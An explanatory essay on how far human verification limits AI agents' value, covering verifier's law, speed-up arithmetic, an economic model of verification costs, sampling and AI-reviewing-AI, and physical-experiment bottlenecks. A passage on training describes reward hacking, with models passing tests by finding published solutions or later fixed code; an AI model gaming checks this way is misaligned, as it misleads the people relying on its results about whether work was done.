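# Human verification as a limit on AI agents, and which tasks can be verified by computer alone

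## What it means to verify an agent's work

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or laboratory equipment. For example, an agent asked to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat in Lisbon in the first week of May might open a rental site, set the filters, compare the listings and return an address. Verifying the agent's work means finding out, by any method, whether the answer is correct and whether it is what the user wanted. This can take longer than the task itself. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reported that for agents that write software, reliable verification has become harder than producing a complex candidate solution.

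People disagree about how much the need for human verification limits the usefulness of agents. Some think it is the main limit. Others think the main limit is physical experiments, which are hard to speed up, and still others expect computers to take over most of the checking. The disagreement is largely about which tasks can be checked quickly and reliably.

### Verdicts and what they rest on

A verifier is whatever returns the verdict on a piece of work: a person, a test program, a simulator, another AI system. A driving examiner is a verifier. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of roughly 150 verifiers for robots, write the idea as a function:

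verifier: (context, candidate) → score

The context is the goal plus whatever the verifier can observe. The candidate is the work being judged. The score can be a pass or fail, a number, or a probability distribution.

A score can meet this definition and still be wrong. Ground truth is the fact that determines whether the verdict is right. For the driving test, it is whether the candidate can drive safely on ordinary roads, and an examiner who watches for forty minutes sees only a sample of the candidate's driving. Across their survey, Wan and colleagues found that a high score is weaker evidence that the robot did the task when the verdict takes fewer resources to produce, comes earlier and comes more often. Robot tasks are hard to verify because the verifier often has to infer success from imperfect camera images. Mathematics and code, they note, have criteria that are better defined and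 easier to apply.

Feedback latency is the time between producing a piece of work and learning whether it was right. It can range from seconds, for a cook salting a soup, to years, for someone waiting for a newly planted apple tree to fruit. Long latency can be dangerous. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives the example of thalidomide, which chemists synthesised before biologists could verify its long-term side effects.

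In silico verification takes place wholly on a computer, by proof, automated test or simulation. For example, an online shop can reject a mistyped card number without asking the bank, because the last digit is a checksum of the others. The checksum doesn't show whether the card belongs to the customer. Larger checks are also limited in what they establish. In *Between Spark and Silicon*, an essay on chip design, Wang (2026) points out that a passing simulation shows only how the design behaved in the runs the engineer executed. Even a formal proof covers only a stated property under stated assumptions. If the specification, the exact statement of what the design must satisfy, is wrong, the proof can succeed and the chip can still do the wrong thing.

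### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

Some tasks take far less effort to check than to do. AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) makes this observation central to its account of what AI will learn to do. In its simplest example, someone solving a sudoku has to try many candidates against the constraints, while someone checking the solution only has to read nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. Similarly, a team of engineers takes years to write a website like Instagram, but a layperson can quickly see whether it works. By contrast, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers more or less means doing the addition again.

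Some tasks are harder to verify than to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but it would take years to establish whether it benefits a general population.

Language models show some of the same pattern when they act as checkers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared how accurately models solve problems with how accurately they judge proposed solutions. Judging accuracy was high relative to solving accuracy on sudoku and on 3SAT, a logic puzzle about finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of short conditions. Matrix multiplication did not show this advantage, which the paper attributes to the lack of a shortcut for verifying a matrix product, but the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found one in the 1970s. Multiplying both sides of the claimed equation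 by a random vector, and repeating this a few times, will almost certainly expose a wrong product with much less work than the full multiplication, though this doesn't help a model that doesn't use the method.

How easy a task is to check depends partly on what the checker knows or has prepared, as Wei emphasizes. Marking a competition mathematics problem is trivial with an answer key, and so is checking many small programs with a good set of test cases. Somebody has to write the key or the tests first, but can then reuse them to check any number of attempts.

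### Verifier's law

Wei infers from this asymmetry what he calls verifier's law, which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at the same time, the verdict closely tracks the solution's real quality, and the verdict comes in degrees, so solutions to the same problem can be ranked. The last property matters least in practice, since averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems also produces a graded score.

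Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that nearly all popular benchmarks have the first four properties. But he acknowledges that a benchmark without them would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence a good deal, because the results show that AI does well on tasks that are easy to verify but offer little comparison with tasks that are not. Wei also calls ease of training "proportional" to verifiability but gives no scale for either. The law is best read as a rule of thumb. Its mechanism is plausible, since fast and accurate verdicts allow many rounds of learning, each carrying a lot of information.

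Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a similar account in November 2025. He said the setting in which a model practises must be resettable, so that each new attempt can begin from the same starting point; efficient, so that the model can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning that an automated process can score each attempt. Wei's list has no equivalent of the first condition, which excludes a lot of ordinary work. For example, a negotiation with a real supplier can't be reset, because the supplier remembers the first attempt.

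A column from the technology publisher O'Reilly quotes Karpathy's summary that older software automates what people can specify, while AI "easily automates what you can verify". As a warning, the column cites the programmer Tim Bray, who read an AI-written biography of himself and found many subtle errors that no one else would have noticed. The facts it got wrong all have a ground truth, but a program could check them only by asking Bray.

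*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) applied this reasoning to all US occupations, using an index of how open each is to automation through this kind of training. Gas plant operators, railroad conductors and aircraft cargo supervisors score high because instruments report the results of their actions immediately, although these jobs score low on general measures of exposure to AI. Chief executives and musicians score low because their success can be a matter of opinion and their surroundings are hard to simulate. Microbiologists also score low, because of their laboratory work. The index assumes that verifiable outcomes are important, so it can show where the law would apply but cannot test it.

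### Verdicts in training and verdicts in use

The law matters because of a training method called reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that whatever led to high scores becomes more likely. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business of building such tasks for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe a typical one. The model receives a software project with a bug and a set of failing tests. It edits the code, and the grader runs the tests and rewards the model if they pass. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, explains that someone who can check the answer has no need "to show the path", so nobody has to demonstrate the repair.

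The method requires many verdicts. It trains an agent on the difference between good and bad attempts at the same task, so a task is useless for training if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Some of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Ten thousand tasks with 64 attempts each would require 640,000 verdicts. If a lawyer spent ten minutes on each, the work would take more than fifty working years.

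When the finished agent is in use, people instead use the verdict to decide whether to accept a particular piece of work, such as a contract for a company to sign or a software change for a maintainer to approve. One verdict may be enough, and it can be slow and expensive, but it has to be right about that piece of work by the standards of the person who will rely on it.

A task can therefore be verifiable in training but not in use. Competition mathematics is the clearest example, because the grader has an answer key during training, but a user who brings a new problem does not. The problem is milder in software. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests while some make better engineering trade-offs than others, and those trade-offs matter to someone who must maintain the code for years. It is just as common for a task to be verifiable in use but not in training.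 A lawyer can check one contract in an afternoon, which is fast enough for releasing it but far too slow for training. Developers can get round this by having people judge a sample and training a second model to imitate their judgments. Wan and colleagues describe this substitution throughout robotics, and how well it works depends on how far the new cases differ from those that people judged.

Occasionally, the check that guides an agent's search also measures what the user wants. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that Wei describes as a very clever form of guess-and-check, works on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven unit hexagons. The size of the outer hexagon guides the search and is also what the user wants to minimize.

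An automated score usually differs somewhat from the goal it is meant to measure, and models learn to exploit the difference during training. This is called reward hacking, which means passing the automated check without doing the intended task. According to one of Barber and Denain's interviewees, a model may search for a published solution, or look up later versions of the software project that already contain the fix. Interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training task. The Qwen Team concluded from its own experiments that no fixed reward remains effective as models become more capable. If that is right, whether a task can be verified depends on how capable the agent is, and a test that was adequate for one model may be too weak for a more capable one.

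### Properties that must hold for every input

A more basic objection is that checking a solution is not always easier than producing one. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post by johnswentworth on the forum LessWrong, argues that people assume otherwise because they think of a biased sample of problems, such as equations and passwords. Checking is easier than solving for these problems, which belong to the class NP, roughly the problems whose solutions are easy to check. The post's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it finishes instead of running forever. Writing one takes a single line, but Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts.

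One commenter replied that a client need not accept awkward cases. A client who orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one of 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller pile instead of trying to measure it. Likewise, a client can send back a program that may or may not halt. The author answered that verification is hard because it has to cover all possible inputs, especially when the producer may have an interest in hiding a fault. It is easier to write secure software than to verify that existing software is secure. Reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every mistake.

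The commenter granted that finding a security hole is hard, but pointed out that once someone has found one, it is easy to confirm by running the attack. A second AI system could then search for flaws, and people would only have to confirm them. Another participant objected that confirming and repairing a series of flaws never provides evidence that none remain.

Much of the disagreement goes away once we specify what the producer has to hand over. Another commenter's example was a number that is the product of two primes. Anyone can make one by multiplying, but checking a large one from scratch means factoring it, which is very hard. If the producer supplies the two primes along with the number, the check is quick. Similarly, there is no general method for deciding whether a program computes what it should, but checking a written proof that it does is routine. A client who can demand such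 evidence, and refuse work that comes without it, recovers most of the asymmetry between producing work and checking it. Without such evidence, claims that something is absent remain hard to verify. Wei's website is partly an example of this, since a layperson can see that the photographs load but not that strangers are unable to read the private messages.

### How checking time caps the speed-up

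Even an entirely reliable check takes time, and simple arithmetic shows how much that matters. The reasoning is Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for computers with many processors. Suppose a task takes *T* hours, of which a share *f* goes on production and the rest on checking, one after the other. An agent makes production *s* times faster and leaves the checking as it was. The task now takes (1 − *f*)*T* + *fT*/*s* hours. Dividing the old time by the new gives the gain:

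*S* = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

As *s* grows, the term *f*/*s* shrinks towards zero and the gain approaches 1/(1 − *f*), which it can never exceed.

Suppose a ten-hour task consists of eight hours of production and two of checking. If production becomes 20 times faster, it takes 0.4 hours and the whole task takes 2.4, which is about 4.2 times as fast as before. Even with instant production, the task would be only 5 times as fast. But people often need longer to check work that they did not do themselves. If checking takes three hours instead of two, the task takes 3.4 hours and the speedup falls from 4.2 to 2.9.

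| Production faster by | Hours of checking | Total hours | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no agent) | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 40 | 2 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| no limit | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 20 | 3 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.4 | 7.1 |

Once the agent is 20 times faster, doubling its speed again adds very little, while halving the checking time raises the gain from 4.2 to 7.1. If half of the agent's attempts fail the two-hour check and it starts over each time, an accepted result takes two rounds on average, or 4.8 hours, and the gain falls from 4.2 to 2.1.

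This result depends on the assumed split between production and checking. In Wang's chip design example, production takes only a fifth of the time, so making it 20 times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of only 1.235. Wang says that the fifth is an illustration and that real projects do not run in a neat sequence. A reviewer can read one piece of work while the agent produces the next. In the ten-hour example, that would remove the 0.4 hours of waiting and raise the reviewer's output to at most five times the old rate, because each piece still needs two hours of attention. The reviewer can clear four pieces in an eight-hour day, so if the agents deliver five, the queue grows by one every day. For this reason, Wang proposes measuring the time from a request to an accepted change instead of the time to the first output that looks finished.

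People also have to specify what they want and correct the agent's errors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) counts this effort along with checking, and assumes that each grows in proportion to the size of the task. If so, better agents reduce the human hours per unit of work, but a task twice as large still takes twice as many. Liang allows that automated checks could remove most of the checking effort where correctness has clear criteria, as in code with tests. The user would still have to specify the task, because a test that can recognise the right answer does not give the agent the user's requirements. In the ten-hour example, a near-instant automatic check would leave only the 0.4 hours of production, a 25-fold gain. Half an hour spent explaining the task to the agent would reduce that to about 11-fold.

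## The view that human verification is the limit

In the ten-hour example, somebody always does the two hours of checking. Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, three business-school researchers, expect firms to skip it in many cases. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, they argue that as AI makes work cheap to produce, people's capacity to check the work and take responsibility for errors becomes scarce. Competition then pushes firms to use agents' work unchecked wherever checking costs too much. If they are right, a shortage of human verification limits how much of the agents' output has real value, but not necessarily how much of it people use.

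The evidence for this view includes the order in which AI products caught on. Chatbots, image generators and tools that write short pieces of code spread first, and users can judge their output in seconds. But these were also the things AI models could do well at the time, so we can't tell from this pattern whether checking or ability was holding back other uses. In *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, an interview with the futures magazine Farsight, Catalini says that the model can already do the work for many complete tasks, and the difficulty lies in checking it and taking responsibility for it.

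### The cost of doing a task and the cost of checking it

The model compares two costs for every task. The cost to automate is

*c*ₐ = *H* / (*K* × (*A* + *P*))

*H* is the task's information entropy, a stand-in for how many things someone has to measure to do the task well. Business strategy has a high *H* because success depends on many subtle variables. *K* is computing power, *A* is public knowledge such as published papers, and *P* is a firm's private knowledge, such as its records of unusual cases. Doubling either computing power or total knowledge halves the cost. Firms hand the task to an agent when *c*ₐ falls below *w*, the wage of a person who could do it. A long education does not protect workers from being replaced this way. In *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, Wu (2026) told a town hall in California that what matters is whether people can measure a task, not whether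 it is routine.

The cost to verify is

*c*ₕ = *w* × *t* / *E*

Here *w* is the wage of the expert who does the checking, *t* is the feedback latency and *E* is the expert's experience. Experience lowers the cost because an experienced expert can often predict the outcome without waiting for it. Verification is affordable when *c*ₕ is below the verification budget *B*, the most anyone will pay to have the task checked.

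Computing power appears only in the first formula, and most of the model's predictions follow from that. New data centres make automation cheaper every year, but they don't give anyone more experience or make a venture investment pay off sooner.

Each task falls into one of four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
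| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The worrying tasks are in the Runaway Risk Zone, where a firm saves money by using an agent but can't afford to check whether the work is good. A haircut is in the Human Artisan Zone, because the customer can check it in a mirror but no cheap machine can cut hair.

### Three tasks

For example, suppose that *K* × (*A* + *P*) is 100, that an expert earns $200 an hour and has an experience of 10, and that nobody will pay more than $2,000 to verify a task.

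| Task | Entropy | Cost to automate | Feedback latency | Cost to verify | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a compiler error | 1,000 | $10 | 3.6 seconds | $0.02 | Safe Industrial |
| Drafting a legal contract | 10,000 | $100 | 3 days | $1,440 | Safe Industrial |
| Choosing a venture investment | 50,000 | $500 | 7 years | $1.2 million | Pure Tacit |

People still choose the investments, because an agent would cost $500 and a person costs $200. If computing power grows fivefold, the agent's cost falls to $100 and the task moves into the Runaway Risk Zone. Verifying it still costs $1.2 million. The fund could then use an agent for half what a person costs, but it would have to wait seven years to learn whether the agent chose well.

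The contract's zone depends on which outcome we use to judge it. The three-day figure is how long the other side's lawyers might take to send back their objections. If the real test is whether the contract survives a dispute two years later, verifying it costs about $350,000, and the contract belongs in the Runaway Risk Zone too.

The paper adds up the tasks to describe a whole economy. Agent measurability, *m*ₐ, is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate, and human measurability, *m*ₕ, is the share that people can afford to verify. The verifiable share, *s*ᵥ, is the share of tasks that meet both conditions. The measurability gap, *m*ₐ − *m*ₕ, is the paper's measure of the verification gap, the difference between the work agents can produce and the work people can verify at acceptable cost. If our three tasks made up the whole economy in equal parts, *m*ₐ and *m*ₕ would both start at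 two thirds and the gap would be zero. After the growth in computing power, *m*ₐ rises to 1 while *m*ₕ stays at two thirds, so the gap is one third.

The gap can be zero even when the problem it is meant to measure remains. If we add haircuts as a fourth task, still too expensive to automate, both *m*ₐ and *m*ₕ become three quarters. The gap is zero again, although an agent is still picking investments that nobody can check. The paper acknowledges this and says the share at risk is really *m*ₐ − *s*ᵥ, which here is one quarter.

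### What unverified work is worth

Catalini, Hui and Wu use the term "Trojan Horse externality" for the damage from unverified work that passes automated tests and uses up real resources but fails to do what people wanted. The amount of such work is (1 − *τ*)(1 − *s*ᵥ)*L*, where *L* is the amount of work agents do, *s*ᵥ is now the verifiable share of that work, and *τ* is the agents' alignment, or how closely they pursue what people intended, on a scale from 0 to 1. If agents do 300 units of work with an alignment of 0.9, and people can verify two thirds of it, 10 units are hidden failures. The firm keeps the savings, while its customers and the public bear much of the damage. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray reports that Catalini compares this to technical debt that builds up unseen until it comes due.

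In this example, 100 units go unverified and only 10 of them are bad. The model still leaves the other 90 out of production because it counts only verified work, even if every agent is perfectly aligned. The conclusion that verification limits the value of agents' work therefore follows almost directly from an assumption. People benefit from many things they never check, such as a pharmacist's arithmetic. If an unchecked agent is right 95 times in 100, its work is worth using as long as an error does less than 19 times as much harm as a correct result does good. This condition probably holds for sorting holiday photographs but certainly not for wiring a house.

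One of the paper's definitions also favours its thesis. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a programmer writes a unit test for it, the paper reclassifies it as execution. Human verification is then whatever checking hasn't yet been automated, so it is bound to look scarce. The model contains no estimate of how much of this checking is left.

### Why the supply of reviewers may shrink

So far the expert's experience has stayed at 10. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect it to fall, because people learn to judge work by doing it. A junior lawyer who drafts a hundred leases alongside a senior one learns which clauses cause trouble, and can later spot those clauses in other people's drafts. If an agent drafts the leases, the firm saves money and the junior misses the lesson. The paper calls this the Missing Junior Loop. In its simplest version, experience changes each year by

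*M* + *R* − *dE*

where *M* is the share of time people spend doing measurable work, *R* is the share they spend on deliberate practice, and *d* is the rate at which experience fades. Experience settles where the gains match the losses, at (*M* + *R*)/*d*.

Suppose people spend 60% of their time doing the work, 10% practising and 30% steering and checking, and that experience fades by 7% a year. Experience then settles at 0.7/0.07, or 10, as in the example. If agents reduce *M*, the share of time spent doing the work, to 25%, experience falls towards 5. After about twelve years it passes 7.2, the level at which verifying the contract costs the full $2,000, and the contract enters the Runaway Risk Zone although nothing about contracts has changed. People could prevent this by practising for about a quarter of their time, and the agents have freed more than enough hours for that. It would be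 harder to get a firm to pay for the practice when the junior may take the skill to a competitor.

Some evidence supports the early part of this story. The paper cites a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap at 19%. The paper also cites Matthew Beane's research on robotic surgery, in which trainee surgeons had to resort to "shadow learning" to acquire essential skills. None of this shows a shortage of competent reviewers yet, but if the theory is right, one would appear only years after hiring fell.

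Catalini told Farsight that his remedy is simulated practice, in which people work through many unusual cases with quick feedback. But according to the paper, agents can also learn any task that people can simulate perfectly, so practice can bring people up to the frontier of what is known but not beyond it.

The prediction also depends on wages, which the calculation above holds fixed. Elsewhere the paper assumes that expert pay rises faster than skill. Under that assumption, the formula implies the opposite, that verification becomes cheaper as experience declines. For the prediction to hold, wages would have to stay high as experts become scarce. That is plausible, but the model doesn't derive it.

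Experienced people may undermine their own position as well. When a senior lawyer corrects an agent's draft, the correction becomes training data, which adds to *P* and makes the next draft cheaper to automate. The paper calls this the Codifier's Curse. A lawyer who refuses to provide corrections gains little, because another lawyer will sell much the same knowledge. But the paper also says some of these records make verification cheaper. For example, a system can learn what to reject from a log of why senior engineers blocked a release. So it isn't clear whether recording expertise widens the gap or narrows it.

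Catalini told Farsight that people who think taste or judgement will protect their work are mostly fooling themselves, and that machines could match human intuition about unfamiliar situations in less than a decade. If so, machines could presumably do much of the checking too. He expects people to keep up by augmenting themselves, eventually with brain-computer interfaces, so the long-run case for human verification is much more speculative than the case for a shortage of it now.

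### Who pays for the wait

The venture investment costs $1.2 million to verify only because the formula multiplies an expert's wage by all seven years, though nobody spends seven years inspecting one investment. A partner in a venture fund usually has several investments running at once, and the formula would count the same person's time once for each. Catalini, Hui and Wu justify this by saying that verification includes the time during which an error could still come to light and the expert is liable for it, so the client is paying for somebody to be responsible for the outcome rather than for "inspection minutes".

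The cost of responsibility can be calculated as the price of review plus insurance, rather than as a wage multiplied by the waiting time. Suppose a lawyer spends three hours reviewing the contract that might fail in a dispute two years later, and charges $600. If there is a 1% chance of a failure that would cost $50,000, the expected loss is $500, which an insurer might cover for $700. The total is then $1,300 instead of $350,000, which puts the contract back in the Safe Industrial Zone.

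The authors largely welcome this. They predict that firms will compete to sell insured results, and they cite ElevenLabs, which launched an insured AI voice agent in February 2026 after simulated attacks produced a risk profile for insurers. In their model, liability works by raising *B*, because a firm that has to pay for failures will spend more on preventing them.

The paper also identifies limits to insurance: insurers need records of how agents fail, and private insurers may be unable to cover the systemic risks of very advanced AI. Many agents run on the same underlying model, so thousands of them could fail together, and an insurer can't spread that risk the way it spreads the risk of house fires. Latency is also a problem because insurers set prices from past claims, and if faults take seven years to surface, so do the claims. Insurance therefore weakens the argument most for common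 tasks with modest, independent losses, and does little for new kinds of work, where nobody knows the odds of failure.

### Checking a sample, or letting AI check

A firm could also check only some of the work. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this sampling "inevitable", but argue that the verified share will still fall as agents produce more. That is true if only inspected pieces count as verified. A reviewer who checks 300 pieces has inspected 3% of a batch of 10,000 but 0.3% of a batch of 100,000.

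The reviewer learns nearly the same amount about the error rate in both cases. If 1% of the pieces were faulty, a random sample of 300 would have less than a 5% chance of containing no faults, so a clean sample is good evidence that the rate is below 1%. Agents can produce ten times as much without more reviewers. This seems to me the most serious problem for the claim that human checking must grow with output.

 

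Sampling has its own weaknesses. An error rate just under 1% still means almost 1,000 faulty pieces in a batch of 100,000. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 pieces will almost never appear in the sample, which is a serious problem if that fault can empty a bank account. Sampling also doesn't shorten the wait for results, since each sampled investment still takes seven years to judge.

The other way to save reviewers' time is to have AI do the checking. In the model, the cost of a check is *ξ*/*K*, where *ξ* is the computation it requires, so the cost falls as computing power, *K*, grows. The formula no longer includes feedback latency, even though an AI reviewer can't know in advance how an investment will turn out. The model accounts for bad verdicts with a penalty, *κ*, which multiplies the rate at which agents drift away from what people want. The authors assume that *κ* is much greater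 than 1, because an agent and a reviewer with similar training will tend to make the same mistakes.

If *κ* were close to 1, AI review would be about as safe as human review and far cheaper, and most of the human limit would disappear. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its tasks wrong and an AI reviewer misses a fifth of the errors, leaving 2%. A second reviewer whose mistakes are independent would reduce that to 0.4%, while one that misses exactly the same errors would leave it at 2%. The paper doesn't estimate *κ*, but there is some evidence that reviewers can differ. In *Agentic Code Review*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) cites a trial of four AI review tools in which 93.4% of the flagged locations were flagged by only one tool, though the trial doesn't show how many bugs all four missed.

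In reply, the paper proposes using reviewers from different model families, which it describes as one of the few ways to reduce shared errors. It even allows that the future may "inevitably" rely on AI to verify AI, as long as human institutions keep the verifiers aligned. This is a considerable concession, because people would then be checking the verifiers, which takes much less of their time than checking the work.

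### Software, office work and science

Osmani agrees that the hard part of software engineering has moved from writing code to deciding whether to trust it. Review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Agents now write it faster than the senior engineer can read it. But he thinks people will no longer read every line. He has AI tools sort incoming pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) and reads the dangerous ones closely himself. He wants people to keep responsibility for the result, to decide whether a change is worth making at all, and to notice requirements that nobody wrote down.

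Osmani describes a developer, Kun Chen, who ships about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing code. Chen writes detailed plans and uses an automated gate to check the results. Osmani warns that this approach suits someone working alone but would be reckless for a team with many users and an old codebase. How much human review an agent needs therefore depends on the damage a mistake could do, much as in the calculation about unchecked work.

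For office work, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey makes a similar case in Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026). He calls the time people spend checking AI output a "verification tax", and defines the net gain as the drafting time saved minus the checking time added. He argues that earlier software rarely imposed this tax because a spreadsheet might contain bad inputs but didn't invent arithmetic. His example is the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which filed an emergency court motion containing fabricated citations that its own review missed and the opposing lawyers found. The case shows that skipping or botching the check can have serious consequences, but one case can't show how much time checking usually takes.

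The mathematician Terence Tao applies the argument to science. In *Terence Tao*, a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that AI has made generating ideas almost effortless, so the bottleneck is now verifying and evaluating them. Scientists can debate one paper and reach a consensus in a few years, but not if a thousand arrive every day. A proof assistant can confirm that a proof is correct, but the importance of the result depends partly on what other people later do with it. Tao doubts that anyone can train a model to judge importance in the way they train it on narrower problems. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports that he also thinks AI-assisted proofs lose much of what mathematicians gain by working slowly, including expertise and a record of instructive dead ends.

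In Tao's historical examples, the wait was for observations. Johannes Kepler had a beautiful theory that the five Platonic solids explained the spacing of the planets, and he could reject it only because Tycho Brahe had spent decades recording the planets' positions. Johann Bode later proposed a numerical rule for the planets' distances from the Sun. Uranus and Ceres both fitted the rule when astronomers discovered them, but Neptune was far off. More reviewers would not have exposed the error sooner, because somebody had to find Neptune first.

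## The view that physical experiment is the limit

Many questions outside astronomy also can't be answered until a physical process finishes. Builders usually test a concrete mix 28 days after pouring it, because concrete takes about that long to reach most of its strength. An engineer with a hundred agents designing mixes and a hundred colleagues reviewing the designs would still wait 28 days for each result. If most of science, medicine and industry works like this, neither cheaper reasoning nor more reviewers would help much.

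People who accept this argument disagree about how fast AI will change things. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts a version of it and expects AI to defeat most diseases within about a decade. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept another version and expect AI's large economic effects to take several decades.

### What limits a very intelligent AI

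In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei considers what "powerful AI" could do. He means millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He borrows an idea from economics to estimate its effects. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots achieves little. Similarly, the marginal return to intelligence is how much a little more intelligence helps when everything else stays the same. Amodei lists five things that can keep it low:

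- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the result of an earlier one.
- A lack of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten days.
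- Constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
- Physical laws, such as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by inventing a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. One reason is that the same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy experiments. He also thinks many of these discoveries could have been made years earlier, and that most don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them all at once.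 But he is very sceptical that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in a single year, because too many animal experiments and new instruments would have to work the first time.

His example of a late discovery is the gene-editing method CRISPR, which came about 25 years after scientists first noticed the bacterial system behind it. But they spent much of that time finding out what the system was. Researchers saw odd repeating DNA in bacteria in 1987. In 2005 they recognised that it contained fragments of viral DNA, which was possible only because others had sequenced viral genomes by then. Two years later, an experiment on bacteria used to make yoghurt confirmed that the system protects against infection. A cleverer biologist in 1987 might have saved some of those years but would still have needed the viral genomes and the experiment.

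The formula from the ten-hour example implies that a project can finish ten times as fast only if the waits that nobody can shorten take up no more than a tenth of its present length. Running many projects at once increases total progress, but it doesn't speed up the development of a single drug or a chain of discoveries that build on one another.

### Learning from real use

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to use those products. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods doesn't produce an equally sudden change in the economy.

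Building a product often requires learning from real use. AlphaZero needed only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop: better cars could drive in more places, which produced data that made them better still. This took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill people, so companies could expand only gradually. Even in booking travel, mistakes are too expensive for an agent to learn by making thousands of them.

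To explain why safety-critical fields adopt complex AI slowly, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. A careful reviewer might have spotted this problem in the list of inputs, so the case is also evidence that human checking matters.

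Adoption takes time even when a product works. Factories saw little productivity gain from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. New knowledge about people is also limited by the need to experiment on them, as in tests of drugs or economic policies. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, allow such experiments to grow rapidly for the sake of AI development.

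### The same premise and two forecasts

Both forecasts assume that intelligence soon runs into limits outside the computer. Amodei thinks this holds even if AI builds more powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor agree. They later restated their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they say it would still hold if AI could improve itself.

The predictions differ partly in scope. Amodei's tenfold estimate is about discoveries in biology, and he argues that effective medicines, unlike many other inventions, usually reach patients once they exist. Narayanan and Kapoor are predicting effects on the whole economy. Both could be right if cures arrive within ten years but insurance offices take thirty to reorganise. They do disagree about whether AI can shorten the waits. Amodei expects better experiments and shorter trials, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety requirements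 to keep the pace slow. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that even Amodei is too cautious, because nobody can be confident that these bottlenecks are unavoidable. That is fair, but it gives no reason to expect a way around any particular bottleneck within a decade.

Neither side has moved much since. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, another Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor repeat that companies have to build products, change how people work and deal with regulation before a new capability affects the economy. In September 2026, Amodei predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). He made this conditional on researchers applying AI at every stage of biomedical research and development, according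 to the Chinese outlet 界面新闻 (Jiemian News, 2026).

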